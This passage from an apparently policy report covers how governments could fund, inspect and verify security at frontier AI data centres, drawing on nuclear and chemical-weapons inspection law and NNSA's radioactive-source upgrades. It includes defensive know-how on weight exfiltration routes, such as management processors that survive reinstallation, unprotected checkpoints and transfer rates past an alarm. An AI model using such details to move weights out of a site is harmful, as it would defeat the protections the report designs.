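The United States also accepts the protocol, except for activities of direct national security significance. Its arrangements with the IAEA let it use managed access to protect confidential business information, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Officials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accompany visits to the sites the commission licenses. Although it has nuclear weapons, the United States volunteered for inspection because Germany and Japan worried that inspections would raise their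 companies' costs and expose their secrets while American rivals escaped, according to an official analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The American offer was critical in persuading them to accept the treaty. AI companies may have the same worries about a programme that inspects only some of them.

### Private chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors visit ordinary chemical companies. A factory that makes pesticides or plastics may use substances that could also go into a nerve agent. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) need to know whether the substances are used that way, but they don't need the factory's recipes, production costs or customers' names.

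The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the treaty's rules on secrecy. Inspectors may ask only for the information they need and must not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to the treaty. The host government can point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Plans and photographs that inspectors need only for one plant can stay locked up there. The final report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

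Chemical weapons inspectors compare a company's production, purchase and shipping records with what it has declared, and check whether its equipment could have made something else. They can also analyse samples. The OPCW has used software that compares a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention and hides the rest, so inspectors can learn that no nerve agent is present without finding out what the company was making.

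The OPCW pays for routine inspections of private industry from its budget, which its member countries fund. The host government pays for its own escorts, and the company pays for its preparations and the staff time spent on the visit.

If an inspector leaks a secret, the OPCW can discipline them and, in a serious case, waive their immunity from prosecution. But under the annex the organisation itself is not liable, so a company whose secret had reached a competitor would have no claim against the OPCW for its loss.

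American companies wanted more protection, and Congress provided it in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. Officials must ask for a company's consent before a routine inspection and, if the company refuses, get an administrative warrant. If a company refuses a challenge inspection, which another country demands because it suspects cheating, officials need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The Act also keeps environmental and workplace-safety officials out of the teams that accompany the inspectors, so that an inspection doesn't lead to an unrelated fine.

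The Act lets a company sue the US government for compensation if an OPCW inspector takes or reveals its secrets without permission. Under the US Code's *Civil liability of United States*, the company sues in the Court of Federal Claims, as though the government had taken its property. It must give a year's notice, during which American officials try to get redress by diplomatic and other means. The company then has to make a plausible initial case that an inspector took or revealed the information without permission. If it does, the government has to disprove the claim.

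Courts seem to have had few chances to apply these rules, so it is hard to say how well they would work. Still, a judge may consider whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. That would help an AI company, which could rarely prove who had passed on an idea but might notice a rival using it soon afterwards.

The Act forbids the government from making anyone give up a constitutional right for the treaty's purposes as a condition of a contract or other benefit. An AI funding programme that pays companies to agree to inspections would need a different clause. It could state exactly which searches the company accepts and protect the company's funding if it refuses any others.

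Protecting company secrets has also limited inspections under this treaty. The US Senate approved it on condition that no sample taken in the United States would leave the country for analysis. This protected American companies, but other governments have to rely on tests done in the United States.

### What the law protects, and its gaps

An AI inspection programme would start with weaker protection than the chemical treaty provides, because it would depend on general laws.

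The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets unless the law authorises them to. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. But the Act doesn't cover most contractors, so a private inspector might face no penalty under it. The Supreme Court decided in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company can't use the Act to sue the person who leaked its secrets. The company can ask a court to stop an agency's planned release, but only before the secret is out.

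FOIA lets anyone ask for a federal agency's records. Its fourth exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades many courts required proof that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

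The Court didn't decide whether the exemption requires the government to promise confidentiality, so an inspection agreement should include a written promise. The agreement should also cover inspectors' notes, because the exemption applies only to information the government obtains from someone else, and a court might treat an inspector's conclusions as the government's own. FOIA's exemptions don't allow agencies to withhold information from Congress.

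US chemical weapons law is stricter than exemption 4, which only permits agencies to withhold companies' confidential information. It forbids them to release that information under FOIA if it comes from chemical inspections, with exceptions that include sharing it with the OPCW and with committees of Congress. Congress could pass a similar rule for AI sites. The rule should still allow each site's overall result to be published, perhaps after the company has had time to fix any weakness, because otherwise the public could not tell whether the programme was working.

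Some information might qualify for CISA's Protected Critical Infrastructure Information scheme, which covers details that companies voluntarily submit about how they protect important systems. That information is exempt from FOIA, and regulators can't use it directly against the company, but an agency can still act on the same facts if it obtains them elsewhere. Records that a company hands over to keep a grant might not count as voluntary submissions. The scheme also might not protect records sent to CAISI, which is part of a different department. Officials should settle both points with CISA before they ask for any information.

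The government may have to compensate a company if it breaks a promise to keep the company's secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed protection for trade secrets in such data, and the Court held that using or revealing the data in breach of that guarantee could be a taking of property, which requires compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted before 1972 or after the law changed in 1978, because it had no comparable guarantee in those periods. A company could therefore lose its claim if the secrecy clause in an AI inspection agreement is vague. Even a successful claim would bring only money and would not make the information secret again.

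Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing the risk, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. The article sets no fine or compensation for a leak, so a company would have to seek a remedy under other European or national law.

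None of these laws fully addresses the concern that one agency will pass what it learns to another. The purpose limit in the model access schedule helps, and the agreement should also name the few offices that may receive the findings.

### Inspectors who change jobs

Federal conflict-of-interest law mainly protects the government's decisions. It would not stop someone from inspecting one AI company and going to build models for its rival days later. Officials commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Former officials also may not represent a new employer before the government on specific matters they handled themselves.

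A contract banning inspectors from joining competitors might not work either, because California, where several leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce such bans. A paid break, like the one between postings at different companies, is more practical. The inspector would stay on the government's payroll for six months after leaving inspection work, with no access to company information and no outside job.

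Suppose a programme has 40 inspectors, each earning $240,000 a year, and ten leave every year. Six months' pay for those ten would cost $1.2 million. The 40 inspectors in the earlier example cost $16 million a year in total, so the breaks would add 7.5%. That seems a fair price, but a weakness in a building could last much longer than six months, so inspectors should also have to keep secrets after the break ends. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave.

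Federal ethics rules generally bar officials from matters involving a company they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. One year may be too short for an inspector who helped build a rival's model, and two years would be safer.

Companies should be able to object to an inspector, but only within limits. Britain can reject an IAEA inspector within three months of hearing the name, and the OPCW gives governments at least 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see confidential information about them. An AI company with an unlimited right to object could use it to get rid of the toughest inspectors. Each company could instead get two objections a year without having to justify them, and need evidence of a conflict of interest for any more.

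### Checking two-person approval without seeing the model

Suppose a government has paid for a system that requires two people to approve any copying of model weights, and an inspector has to confirm that it works. The company is willing to help, but it doesn't want the inspector to learn the model's design, and a list of files could reveal much of it. The size of the files shows roughly how many numbers the model contains, and their names may describe how its parts fit together.

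This illustrative inspection takes one day and uses methods that exist now.

1. **Agree on the question.** A week before the visit, the two sides define copying to include backups and transfers between data centres. "Two people" means two employees with separate security keys, neither of whom can reset the other's key. The company lists the six systems that store weights, labelled A to F.
2. **Store a dummy file.** The inspector brings a file of random data, picks a system on the day and watches an engineer store the file there under the same rule that protects the weights.
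3. **Try to break the rule.** The engineer tries to copy the dummy with no approval, with one person's approval and with two approvals from one person using two accounts. All three attempts should fail. A fourth attempt, with two people's approval, should succeed. If it doesn't, the first three may have failed for some other reason, such as a disconnected machine.
4. **Try to go round the rule.** The engineer repeats the attempt through the backup software, an administrator's account and any account reserved for emergencies.
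5. **Test a real file.** A company could protect the dummy better than the weights. The inspector therefore picks a real file by number from a list with the names covered, and the engineer asks to copy it with only one approval. The destination is a folder that can hold only a few kilobytes, so that even if the rule fails, nobody ends up with a usable copy. The system should refuse because an approval is missing, and not because the folder is full.
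6. **Check past copies.** A short program reads the company's log of every copy made since the last visit and counts those without two different approvers. The inspector has already read the program and tried it on an invented log containing known violations. It displays only two numbers, such as 400 copies and no violations.
7. **Look for missing entries.** The inspector compares the total with a separate record of large transfers that the network equipment keeps. If the network shows 403 and the log shows 400, the company has to explain the other three.

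The inspector repeats steps 2 to 5 on each of the six systems, and also asks a few approvers in private whether they have ever lent anyone their key.

The sixth step covers every entry in the log because one unapproved copy is enough for a theft. If just one of 400 entries were a violation, an inspector who checked 59 at random would have about a 15% chance of finding it. An inspector who read all 400 by hand would learn much more about the company's work than the two numbers reveal.

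The program is a simple version of what nuclear inspectors call an information barrier. The barrier described in a UK government (2010) account of research with Norway takes data from a measuring device, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a pass or a fail. The company needs to know that the program doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector needs to know that nobody has rigged it to pass, so both should read it beforehand and run it on a machine that neither can alter alone.

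| Part of the inspection | What the inspector sees | What the company covers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying attempts | The request, the approvals and the system's reply | File names, sizes and folder layout |
| Approval rule | How many people must approve, and who can change the rule | Names of models and projects |
| Log of past copies | Total copies and number of violations | Individual entries, unless there is a violation |
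| Approvers | A code for each person, and the people chosen for interview | Other employees' names |

The inspector records the time and result of each attempt, along with anything the company refused to show. These notes and a copy of the log stay on site in a cabinet with two locks, and each side keeps one key.

Only a one-page report and a digital fingerprint of the notes and the log leave the site. The report gives the results and any restrictions. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the contents of the notes and the log. Nobody could work out the contents of a long log from its fingerprint, but if someone changed a single entry, the fingerprint would no longer match, so the next inspector could tell whether the records were still the originals.

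The company has a day to check the report for secrets. It can ask the inspector to reword a sentence that reveals one, but it can't change a result or remove a mention of something it kept hidden.

### When secrecy makes a finding too weak

Some restrictions barely affect the result. The inspector in the example doesn't need a file's name or size, so the company can hide them without affecting the finding. Other restrictions remove the evidence for the finding. If the company also hid the approvers' codes, for instance, the inspector couldn't tell two people from one person with two accounts.

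A rough calculation can show how much a restriction matters. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a route exists for copying the weights without two approvals. If a full inspection would find such a route 90% of the time and finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 2%. If the company's restrictions mean the inspector would find it only 30% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 15%. An official who can't roughly estimate these numbers for a real inspection should hesitate to rely on it.

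A finding is also too weak if the company chose which systems and files to test, or if only the company had examined the program the inspector used, because the company has then largely inspected itself.

The report needs a third result besides pass and fail. If the company closes system F to the inspector, the inspector can confirm that the rule works on the other five systems but should record the overall result as "could not determine". A thief needs only one unprotected copy, and there could be one in F. This result doesn't accuse the company of anything, since it may have a good reason for closing F, such as another customer's data on the same machines.

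The company should then be allowed to offer another way to answer the question. It might let one government engineer with a security clearance run the tests on system F alone and report only whether the tests passed. If it refuses that too, officials should treat the security measure as unproven and withhold any payment that depends on it.

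## Carrying out a security upgrade step by step

After deciding how to pay for security and how to inspect it, the government and the company still have to install the equipment in a building that is in use. The work has eight steps: agreeing on what kind of attacker to defend against, surveying the site, choosing the measures, signing the agreement, installing the equipment, testing it, training the staff and handing everything over. The closest American precedent is a programme that has given free security upgrades to hospitals, universities and companies that hold dangerous radioactive material.

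### Free upgrades for radioactive sources

Hospitals use caesium-137 to treat blood before transfusions and cobalt-60 to treat cancer. The material is sealed in a metal capsule called a source. A terrorist who stole one could combine it with explosives to make a dirty bomb, which would probably kill few people but could force a city to abandon and decontaminate whole districts. The hospital would bear only a small part of that cost, much as an AI company would bear only part of the harm from a stolen model.

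In 2008 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, began offering these sites voluntary security upgrades beyond what their regulator required. NNSA's *ORS Site Protection Enhancements* (2023) describes the original terms. Government experts assess the site and propose improvements, and the government pays to install them once the site agrees. The equipment includes door alarms, cameras, radiation sensors and hardened plates that make a source more difficult to remove.

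The best evidence on the results is *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. By March 2012 the National Nuclear Security Administration had spent about $105 million and upgraded 321 of the 1,503 medical sites on its high-risk list, at an average cost of $317,800. It expected to finish the rest by 2025, at a total cost of $608 million.

Refusals explain very little of that gap, because only 14 sites had said no. Nine wanted no help, three would not accept the full set of measures, and two were either facing bankruptcy or planning to get rid of their sources. NNSA officials told the auditors that they limited publicity to avoid signing up more sites than they could soon pay for. An AI programme with only ten sites could probably find the money, but a single refusal would leave a tenth of them unprotected.

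GAO's auditors visited 26 hospitals and medical facilities and found alarming security weaknesses. One hospital kept a machine containing caesium on a wheeled pallet near a loading dock, and the corridor camera pointed away from the room. The hospital had passed its latest security inspection. At another, someone had written the lock's combination on the door frame. A third gave at least 500 people unescorted access to its radioactive sources. GAO partly blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, which did not specify whether a hospital needed cameras or alarms.

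Thirteen of the 26 had received the free upgrades and three more were getting them. Officials at 11 of those 16 said the programme had improved their security. This is weak evidence, since people who receive free equipment have a reason to praise it, and the auditors did not measure how much harder theft had become. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2014) also called for more action at industrial companies. The regulator has been slow to respond to GAO more generally. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the regulator had carried out none of the nine recommendations the auditors had marked as priorities in May 2025, and the security of radioactive sources was among the areas that still needed attention.

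The terms have since become less generous. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) announced that the programme would generally stop providing physical upgrades and would make sites responsible for maintaining existing ones. Congress then gave the programme $258 million for fiscal 2026, more than the department had requested. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists cyber security, transport security, and the removal and replacement of sources among the uses for the extra money. According to the same document, the programme offers technical advice, training and exercises to sites that keep their sources. The department's web page *Office of Radiological Security (ORS)* still includes protection upgrades among the programme's services, so some sites may still get them, but a hospital that applies now should not count on free cameras.

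The programme now prefers to remove the danger altogether. Hirsch (2025) explains in *Office of Radiological Security* that it removes a hospital's caesium machine free of charge, a service worth $500,000, and repays half the price of an X-ray replacement once the new machine is in use. Participation was voluntary, but by July 2025 the programme had eliminated, or signed contracts to eliminate, 91% of the country's caesium blood irradiators.

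### The steps at an AI site

The table shows one way to divide the work at a frontier AI site where a developer, a cloud company and a landlord each control a part.

| Step | Who decides | Who pays | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the attacker | The government, after hearing the company | The government | Officials pick an attacker that the budget can stop |
| Survey the site | A joint team | The government for its surveyors, the firms for their staff | Surveyors miss what another firm controls |
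| Choose the measures | The company proposes and the government approves | Both, as agreed beforehand | The measures slow the work, so staff find ways round them |
| Sign the agreement | The government and all three firms | Each side pays its own lawyers | Nobody has promised to pay the running costs |
| Install | The company, to an agreed timetable | The government pays its share in stages | The company replaces its chips before the equipment arrives |
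| Test | A team independent of the installers | The government | The parts work but the whole system doesn't |
| Train the staff | The company and the government | The government for instructors, the firms for staff time | Nobody on the night shift dares to act on an alarm |
| Hand over | The government accepts the work | The company from then on, unless the agreement says otherwise | The equipment falls out of use |

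### Agreeing on the attacker

Security planners cannot judge whether a site's protection is good enough without knowing who might attack it. At many nuclear sites they use a design basis threat, a written description of the attackers that a site must be able to stop, including their number, training, weapons and tactics. The hospitals had no such description. Police in states with a lot of radioactive material told GAO that this was an inherent weakness in the rules. The regulator answered that hospitals varied too much and that analysing each one would take too many resources. NNSA used a standard threat scenario for its own assessments, which gave its designers a defined threat to plan against.

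An AI programme would cover so few sites that it could describe the assumed attacker separately for each one. RAND's security levels are a starting point, but they don't specify whether an engineer should assume that the thief has an accomplice on the staff. An illustrative description might assume that the attacker has a year to prepare, knows of some unpublished software flaws, and controls one employee with ordinary administrator rights at any of the three firms. It might also include two intruders who could enter the building disguised as technicians. It could leave out an armed assault, which would be a matter for the police and the armed forces.

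The government should make this decision, because it has the intelligence about foreign spies and is paying for protection that the company would not buy. The company should be able to comment, and a few of its staff will need security clearances to read the secret parts. If the budget only covers protection against a weaker attacker than the one officials fear, the agreement should include that limit so that nobody later assumes the site is safe from everyone.

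The two sides should also review the description every year. AI is making attacks cheaper and helping attackers exploit new software flaws faster, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July as SP 800-239. Criminal gangs may soon be able to carry out attacks that only states can carry out today.

### Surveying the site

With limited money, the government first has to decide which sites to survey. NNSA ranks sites by how useful their material would be in a dirty bomb, how well they protect it, the local threat and how close they are to a likely target. It also considers which sites have volunteered and which it can upgrade cheaply together. By March 2012 it had finished upgrading three of Hawaii's five medical sites but none of the 36 in Michigan or the 27 in Wisconsin. It started in Hawaii partly because it could also secure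 a large amount of non-medical caesium there. An AI programme with a handful of sites has less need to save on travel, so it should start where a theft would do the most harm and current protection is weakest.

The surveyors will need a short secrecy agreement with all three firms before they arrive, because thieves could use their notes. The surveyors also need the firms to be honest with them. NNSA did not show its assessments to the hospitals' regulators, for fear that hospitals would start hiding their problems. But this meant an inspector could approve a hospital without knowing about faults that another federal agency had already recorded. If Congress creates a security regulator for AI sites, one compromise would be to withhold each survey from the regulator for 90 days while the company makes repairs, unless there is an immediate danger.

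Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing part of a data centre into four zones, which make a useful checklist:

- The computing zone contains the chips that train and run models.
- The storage zone holds the training data and the models.
- The access zone connects the site to customers, staff and outside sources of data.
- The management zone lets administrators monitor and control the machines.

Surveyors should trace every route that model weights could take between these zones or out of the site. They should take particular care with the management zone. Each server has a small separate processor that lets administrators restart the server or change its settings remotely, whatever its main software is doing. Malicious code on this processor can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

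The NIST draft doesn't cover the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the suppliers or the staff, which NIST has left to a separate project. A survey that followed only the draft would miss all of these.

Surveyors also have to ask about saved copies. During a long training run, a company regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model that lets it restart training after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A hypothetical company that saved a checkpoint every three hours for 60 days and deleted none would have 480.

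Some problems can be fixed without a project. The hospitals could have wiped the combination off the door frame and moved the camera the same day. An AI company should immediately close old accounts and delete checkpoints it no longer needs, at its own expense. Deleting checkpoints is also the nearest it can come to the hospitals' removal of caesium. MPC&A also began with quick repairs and left more complete systems until later.

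### Choosing the measures

NNSA designs security upgrades so that, once an alarm goes off, the barriers delay a thief for longer than responders take to arrive. Many hospitals have no armed guards, so NNSA sends alarms and video to the local police and slows the thief with cages, hardened doors and plates inside the machine.

The same principle applies to data. Suppose an alarm sounds as soon as somebody starts copying a two-terabyte model, and staff take four hours to cut the connection. On an uncapped 10-gigabit connection, the thief would have the whole model by then. With the 10-megabit cap from the earlier examples, the thief would have about 18 gigabytes, or less than 1% of it. A government that pays for the cap should therefore make sure the site also has an alarm and people to respond to it.

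A complete plan needs much more than a cap. Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress divides the work needed to reach SL5 into five areas: hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared operations. Nevo wants the government to study which existing buildings it could convert, so the division below between what a working site can add and what must be built in from the start is only a rough judgement.

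| Area | What a working site can add | What has to be built in |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Tamper seals, a hardware cap on outgoing data, checks on new equipment | Chips that keep data encrypted during processing, protection against tampering inside the chip |
| Software | Audits, safer replacements for weak components, tighter control of updates | Very little, though rewriting old code can take years |
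| Personnel | Background checks, fewer people with access, protection for threatened staff | Nothing |
| Facilities | Guards, cameras, stronger doors, locked cages round the most sensitive racks | Shielding against leaking signals, separate rooms and routes for sensitive equipment |
| Shared operations | Mock attacks, threat intelligence, a direct line to the security agencies | Nothing |

Hardware protection is difficult to add because the most useful kind is built into the chips, and a company won't throw away thousands of working chips to get it, so it has to wait until it next buys chips. The government can help by paying for research and by releasing technology it already has. Nevo notes that officials have kept some anti-tampering methods secret, and suggests licensing them to industry.

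Software changes need no building work, but the leading companies' code can run to billions of lines. Nevo proposes that the NSA share its methods of searching code for flaws and that the Pentagon's DARPA develop tools to replace unsafe components without changing what the program does. DARPA would also expand its work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified.

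Personnel measures are the quickest to start but may raise legal problems, because employment law limits what a company can ask about its staff. Nevo suggests changing the law where necessary and points to the nuclear industry as a precedent. Shared operations are mostly government services, such as warnings about foreign spies and mock attacks by government hackers, and could begin before anyone orders equipment.

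Facilities are the area where an old building is most likely to hold a site back. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is doing, and shielding a whole hall already full of racks would be slow and expensive. A company might have to move its most sensitive work to a smaller, shielded room, or accept that the site will not reach SL5.

A designer looking for a ready-made list of measures won't find a complete one. The NIST draft makes six recommendations for AI data centres:

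1. Protect the access zone, and log what users ask and how the models respond.
2. Monitor the whole computing environment, including who uses each model and each set of data.
3. Check every user, device and program continuously instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network, and use hardware that can verify its own software.
4. Require a person's final approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.
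5. Make sure that training can continue when machines fail.
6. Build in security and ways of checking it from the start.

These are sensible but too general to put in a contract. For instance, the draft calls for strong monitoring but does not specify how quickly staff must notice a large transfer. It is more specific about the cap, noting that some high-security data centres can limit the speed of their incoming and outgoing connections. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026 and intends the draft as groundwork for later guidelines.

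The Foundation for American Innovation compared several widely used security standards, including NIST's and the international standard ISO 27001, with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well for ordinary data centres but that their authors did not design them for AI training. It found six main gaps:

- **Traffic inside the site.** Ordinary defences watch data entering and leaving, while most of the traffic at a training site passes between its own chips, where there are few places to inspect it.
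- **The management network.** An intruder who controls it can spread through the whole cluster.
- **Suppliers.** So few companies make the specialised equipment that buyers have little power to demand better security.
- **Checkpoints.** The standards say too little about protecting them from theft or alteration.
- **Detection and response.** Normal monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data, and stopping a training run to investigate is expensive.
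- **Physical security.** The standards rarely ask for protection against leaking signals except at classified sites.

The foundation recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and adding rules for AI sites. A funding agreement could do the same, with an annex on the management network, the checkpoints and the cap. The analysis covers only sites with one owner and one user. A site shared by three firms would also need rules on who protects the connections between them.

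The company should propose the measures, because its engineers know what would interrupt training, and the government should check whether they would stop the agreed attacker. Separating essential measures from optional ones helps. Three hospitals turned NNSA down because they did not want the full set, and a smaller package might have been better than nothing. At an AI site, though, the government should refuse to pay for a cap on one connection if the company insists on leaving another open.

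### Signing the agreement

NNSA asked each hospital to sign a statement promising to run, test and maintain the equipment once the government's warranty ended. It asked after the experts had finished the design but before installation began, which was sensible because both sides then knew what they were agreeing to. But the statement was not legally binding, and nine hospital and police officials told GAO that this limited what the programme could achieve.

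An AI agreement should legally bind all three firms. It needs to set out the access schedule, the secrecy rules, the design, the timetable, the price, the test the equipment must pass, and who pays if the work costs more than expected.

The agreement should also say who pays for lost computing time. If installing the cap meant shutting down 100,000 chips for three days, the company would lose $14.4 million, assuming an illustrative value of $2 per chip per hour. A company that discovers this after signing will want to postpone the work. The simplest solution is to include the loss in the project's cost from the beginning and limit how many hours the company can charge for.

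Running costs can deter a site even when they look small. NNSA estimated that a hospital would pay about $10,000 a year to run its system, or roughly 3% of the average installation cost. One hospital in a large city, which the police considered high-risk, still refused the upgrade because of the upkeep. In the earlier illustration of an AI upgrade, a year's running costs come to 20% of the installation cost. An AI company is richer than a hospital, but it will still want to know that figure before it signs.

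Others will say they are about to move. A blood bank told the auditors that it was waiting for a new building, which it expected to occupy within three years. Its staff agreed that its machine was vulnerable in the meantime, but it joined the programme only after GAO raised the matter with NNSA. An AI company that plans to replace its chips next year could give the same excuse. The agreement could then start with measures the company can take with it, such as background checks and portable equipment, and leave the building work for the new site.

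### Installing the equipment

Private contractors did most of NNSA's installation work, while national laboratory staff did the assessments and supervised. The private sector received 72% of the programme's spending on medical sites up to early 2012. An AI programme would probably rely on contractors too, because the government doesn't have hundreds of spare engineers who understand AI clusters.

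The contractors are a risk because they can enter sensitive rooms and handle equipment that will control the company's data. Both sides should approve them by name. The company should escort them and check that the software on each device is what the manufacturer supplied. The contractors don't need access to real model weights.

A company can fit some equipment without stopping work. Guo and Tomlinson note that machines at large AI sites fail every day, sometimes every hour, so companies need systems that let training continue without the broken ones. The same systems would let contractors take a few racks out of service at a time. A cap on the main outgoing connection is different because all the traffic passes through that connection. The company could run the new connection alongside the old one for a week, then switch over during planned maintenance and physically remove the old one.

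Some protection is easier to install at the factory. NNSA worked with manufacturers of medical machines to fit its hardened plates to new machines as well as those already in hospitals. If a chip or server maker built similar protection into its products, the government could pay for one design and every later buyer would benefit, including companies that had refused to join the programme.

The government could pay 30% of the money on delivery, 50% after installation, and the last 20% once the equipment passes its test. If the work runs late, the government and the facility's owner should check whether the design still fits the site before spending more. For example, a bandwidth cap designed for last year's network may not cover a connection added since.

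### Testing the whole system

Each part of a security system can work while the system fails. The traffic cap may work and the alarm may sound, but nobody will cut the connection if the alarm goes to an engineer who has left the company. The acceptance test should therefore follow a mock theft from beginning to end.

In an illustrative test, a government team plays the agreed attacker and uses an ordinary administrator's login details to try to move a large dummy file out of the site. The site passes if staff notice the attempt within ten minutes, cut the connection within four hours, and let no more than 20 gigabytes out. The company also measures how much the new equipment slows training. If the slowdown exceeds the agreed limit, say 1%, the designers have to fix that too, because engineers under pressure will otherwise look for a way to turn the equipment off.

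The team needs written permission from all three firms, a list of systems it must not touch, and a phone number to call to stop the test at once. Nobody should try the methods for the first time on a system that is training a valuable model.

Nevo proposes harder tests every three months, led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA, with rapid repair of any critical weakness they find. But a company may be much more willing to agree to a single acceptance test than to let intelligence officers break into its systems four times a year. The government could offer the harder tests once the two sides have worked together for a while.

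### Training staff and handing over

At the 26 facilities GAO visited, none of the people in charge of protecting the sources had received training in how to apply the regulator's security rules. Many were experts in radiation safety or managing buildings who had taken on security as an extra duty. Inspectors took a five-day course, but six of the 48 GAO interviewed still didn't feel comfortable inspecting security.

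NNSA offers a three-day course on responding to alarms, which hospital staff and local police can attend together. According to the Department of Energy, more than 7,100 people have taken it. The programme also runs discussion exercises in which officials work through an imaginary attack on their own site without being blamed for mistakes. AI companies could copy both. The government would pay for the instructors and the secret material, and the firms would give their staff time to take part.

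Staff may find it hardest to learn when to act. In the earlier illustration, stopping 100,000 chips costs $200,000 an hour, so an engineer who sees an alarm at three in the morning may prefer to wait for a manager. The company should decide beforehand which alarms require staff to cut the outgoing connection immediately, and promise in writing not to punish anyone for a false alarm. The training run can continue without that connection if the chips can keep working on data already inside the site.

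At the handover, the company takes over the equipment and the government confirms that the equipment has passed the test. The company should receive the plans, the test results, a list of spare parts and the names of people to call when something breaks. It should also change every password and key that the contractors used. Both sides keep a signed list of the equipment and its locations so that an inspector can later tell what has changed.

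After the equipment started working, NNSA covered maintenance for three to five years, at an average of about $40,000 a year for each hospital, including visits to check that staff were using the system properly. A similar period of support would help an AI company, whose staff will find problems that did not appear in the test. But the company should have its own budget for the equipment from the first day, because hospitals learned in 2025 that the government could decide to pass the warranty costs on to them as well.

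### Building a government-owned site instead

A government that doesn't want to negotiate all this could build its own secure data centre. Nevo recommends doing it in three stages. The first is to study existing buildings and construction methods. The second is to build a small prototype that can run models but not train them. Engineers would use it to test equipment and train staff, and it could also hold a model that a company found to be dangerous after training it. The third is to build a set of full-size SL5 sites that the government would own and private partners would help run, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

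The full-size sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Nevo. Much smaller estimates attributed to RAND put a proof-of-concept secure data centre at $37 million to $50 million and a larger one at $277 million to $345 million. Neither amount could equip a site for frontier training, since 100,000 chips alone would cost $3 billion at an illustrative $30,000 each. Before budgeting with either estimate, an official should check RAND's own calculations to see whether they include chips, land, power and running costs.

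| | Upgrading private sites | Building a government-owned site |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 billion for ten sites over five years, using the earlier illustrative upgrade | Tens of billions of dollars for full-size sites |
| First benefits | Within months for staff checks and simple repairs | After years of design and construction |
| Highest likely protection | Limited by the building and the chips already in it | SL5, if the design works |
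| Access for inspectors | The government has to negotiate it | The government controls it |
| Models protected | Those at companies that take part | Only those that companies move there |

The designers of a new site can shield the building, separate the networks and choose the chips before anyone moves in, and only people the government has vetted would enter. Building a new site may be the only approach that works against the most capable attackers, because nobody has yet shown that a company can convert a busy commercial data centre to SL5.

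However, the government's record on secure buildings is discouraging. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that NNSA is managing 28 major construction projects, with a combined cost of more than $30 billion. Since GAO's 2023 report, cost overruns on the projects under construction had grown from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion, and their combined delays had grown from nine years to 30. A data centre is simpler than a plant that handles plutonium, so these figures may overstate the risk. But even a two-year delay could leave the government with outdated chips by the time the building is finished.

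The companies would also have to use the government's building. A developer that trained its model there might still want copies at its own sites to serve customers, and a thief would then go after those. Putting several companies' best models in one place would create a very attractive target. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also gives developers a reason to worry about leaving their most valuable property in a building the government controls.

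The prototype looks like the best use of public money among the three stages. It would cost far less than a full-size site, and companies could use its tested designs in their next buildings, where shielding and better chips are cheapest to include. Meanwhile, the government could upgrade existing sites as far as their buildings allow. If the prototype showed that SL5 was achievable but no company was willing to build to that standard, the case for a full-size government site would be much stronger.

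## Accounting for chips, model weights and computation

A company needs accounts of its chips, model weights and computation to tell whether something has already left a site, or whether someone is using the chips for undeclared work. Stronger walls and networks don't show either. Nuclear plants have kept accounts of their material for decades, and the MPC&A programme bought measuring equipment for Russian sites so that they could do the same. The nuclear method works for the chips at an AI site, but it can't reveal the theft of model weights.

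### The balance at a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant regularly measures everything it holds and calculates its material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 190 and measures 507.5 at the end. It should have 510, so 2.5 kilograms are unaccounted for.

This gap doesn't prove that anyone stole plutonium, because scales and radiation detectors are imperfect and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. The plant's accountants therefore compare the gap with the combined error of all their measurements. If that error has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, a plant where nothing was stolen would show a shortfall of 2.5 kilograms or more about one time in ten. If the standard deviation is half a kilogram, measurement error would almost never produce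 such a gap, and the plant has to explain it.

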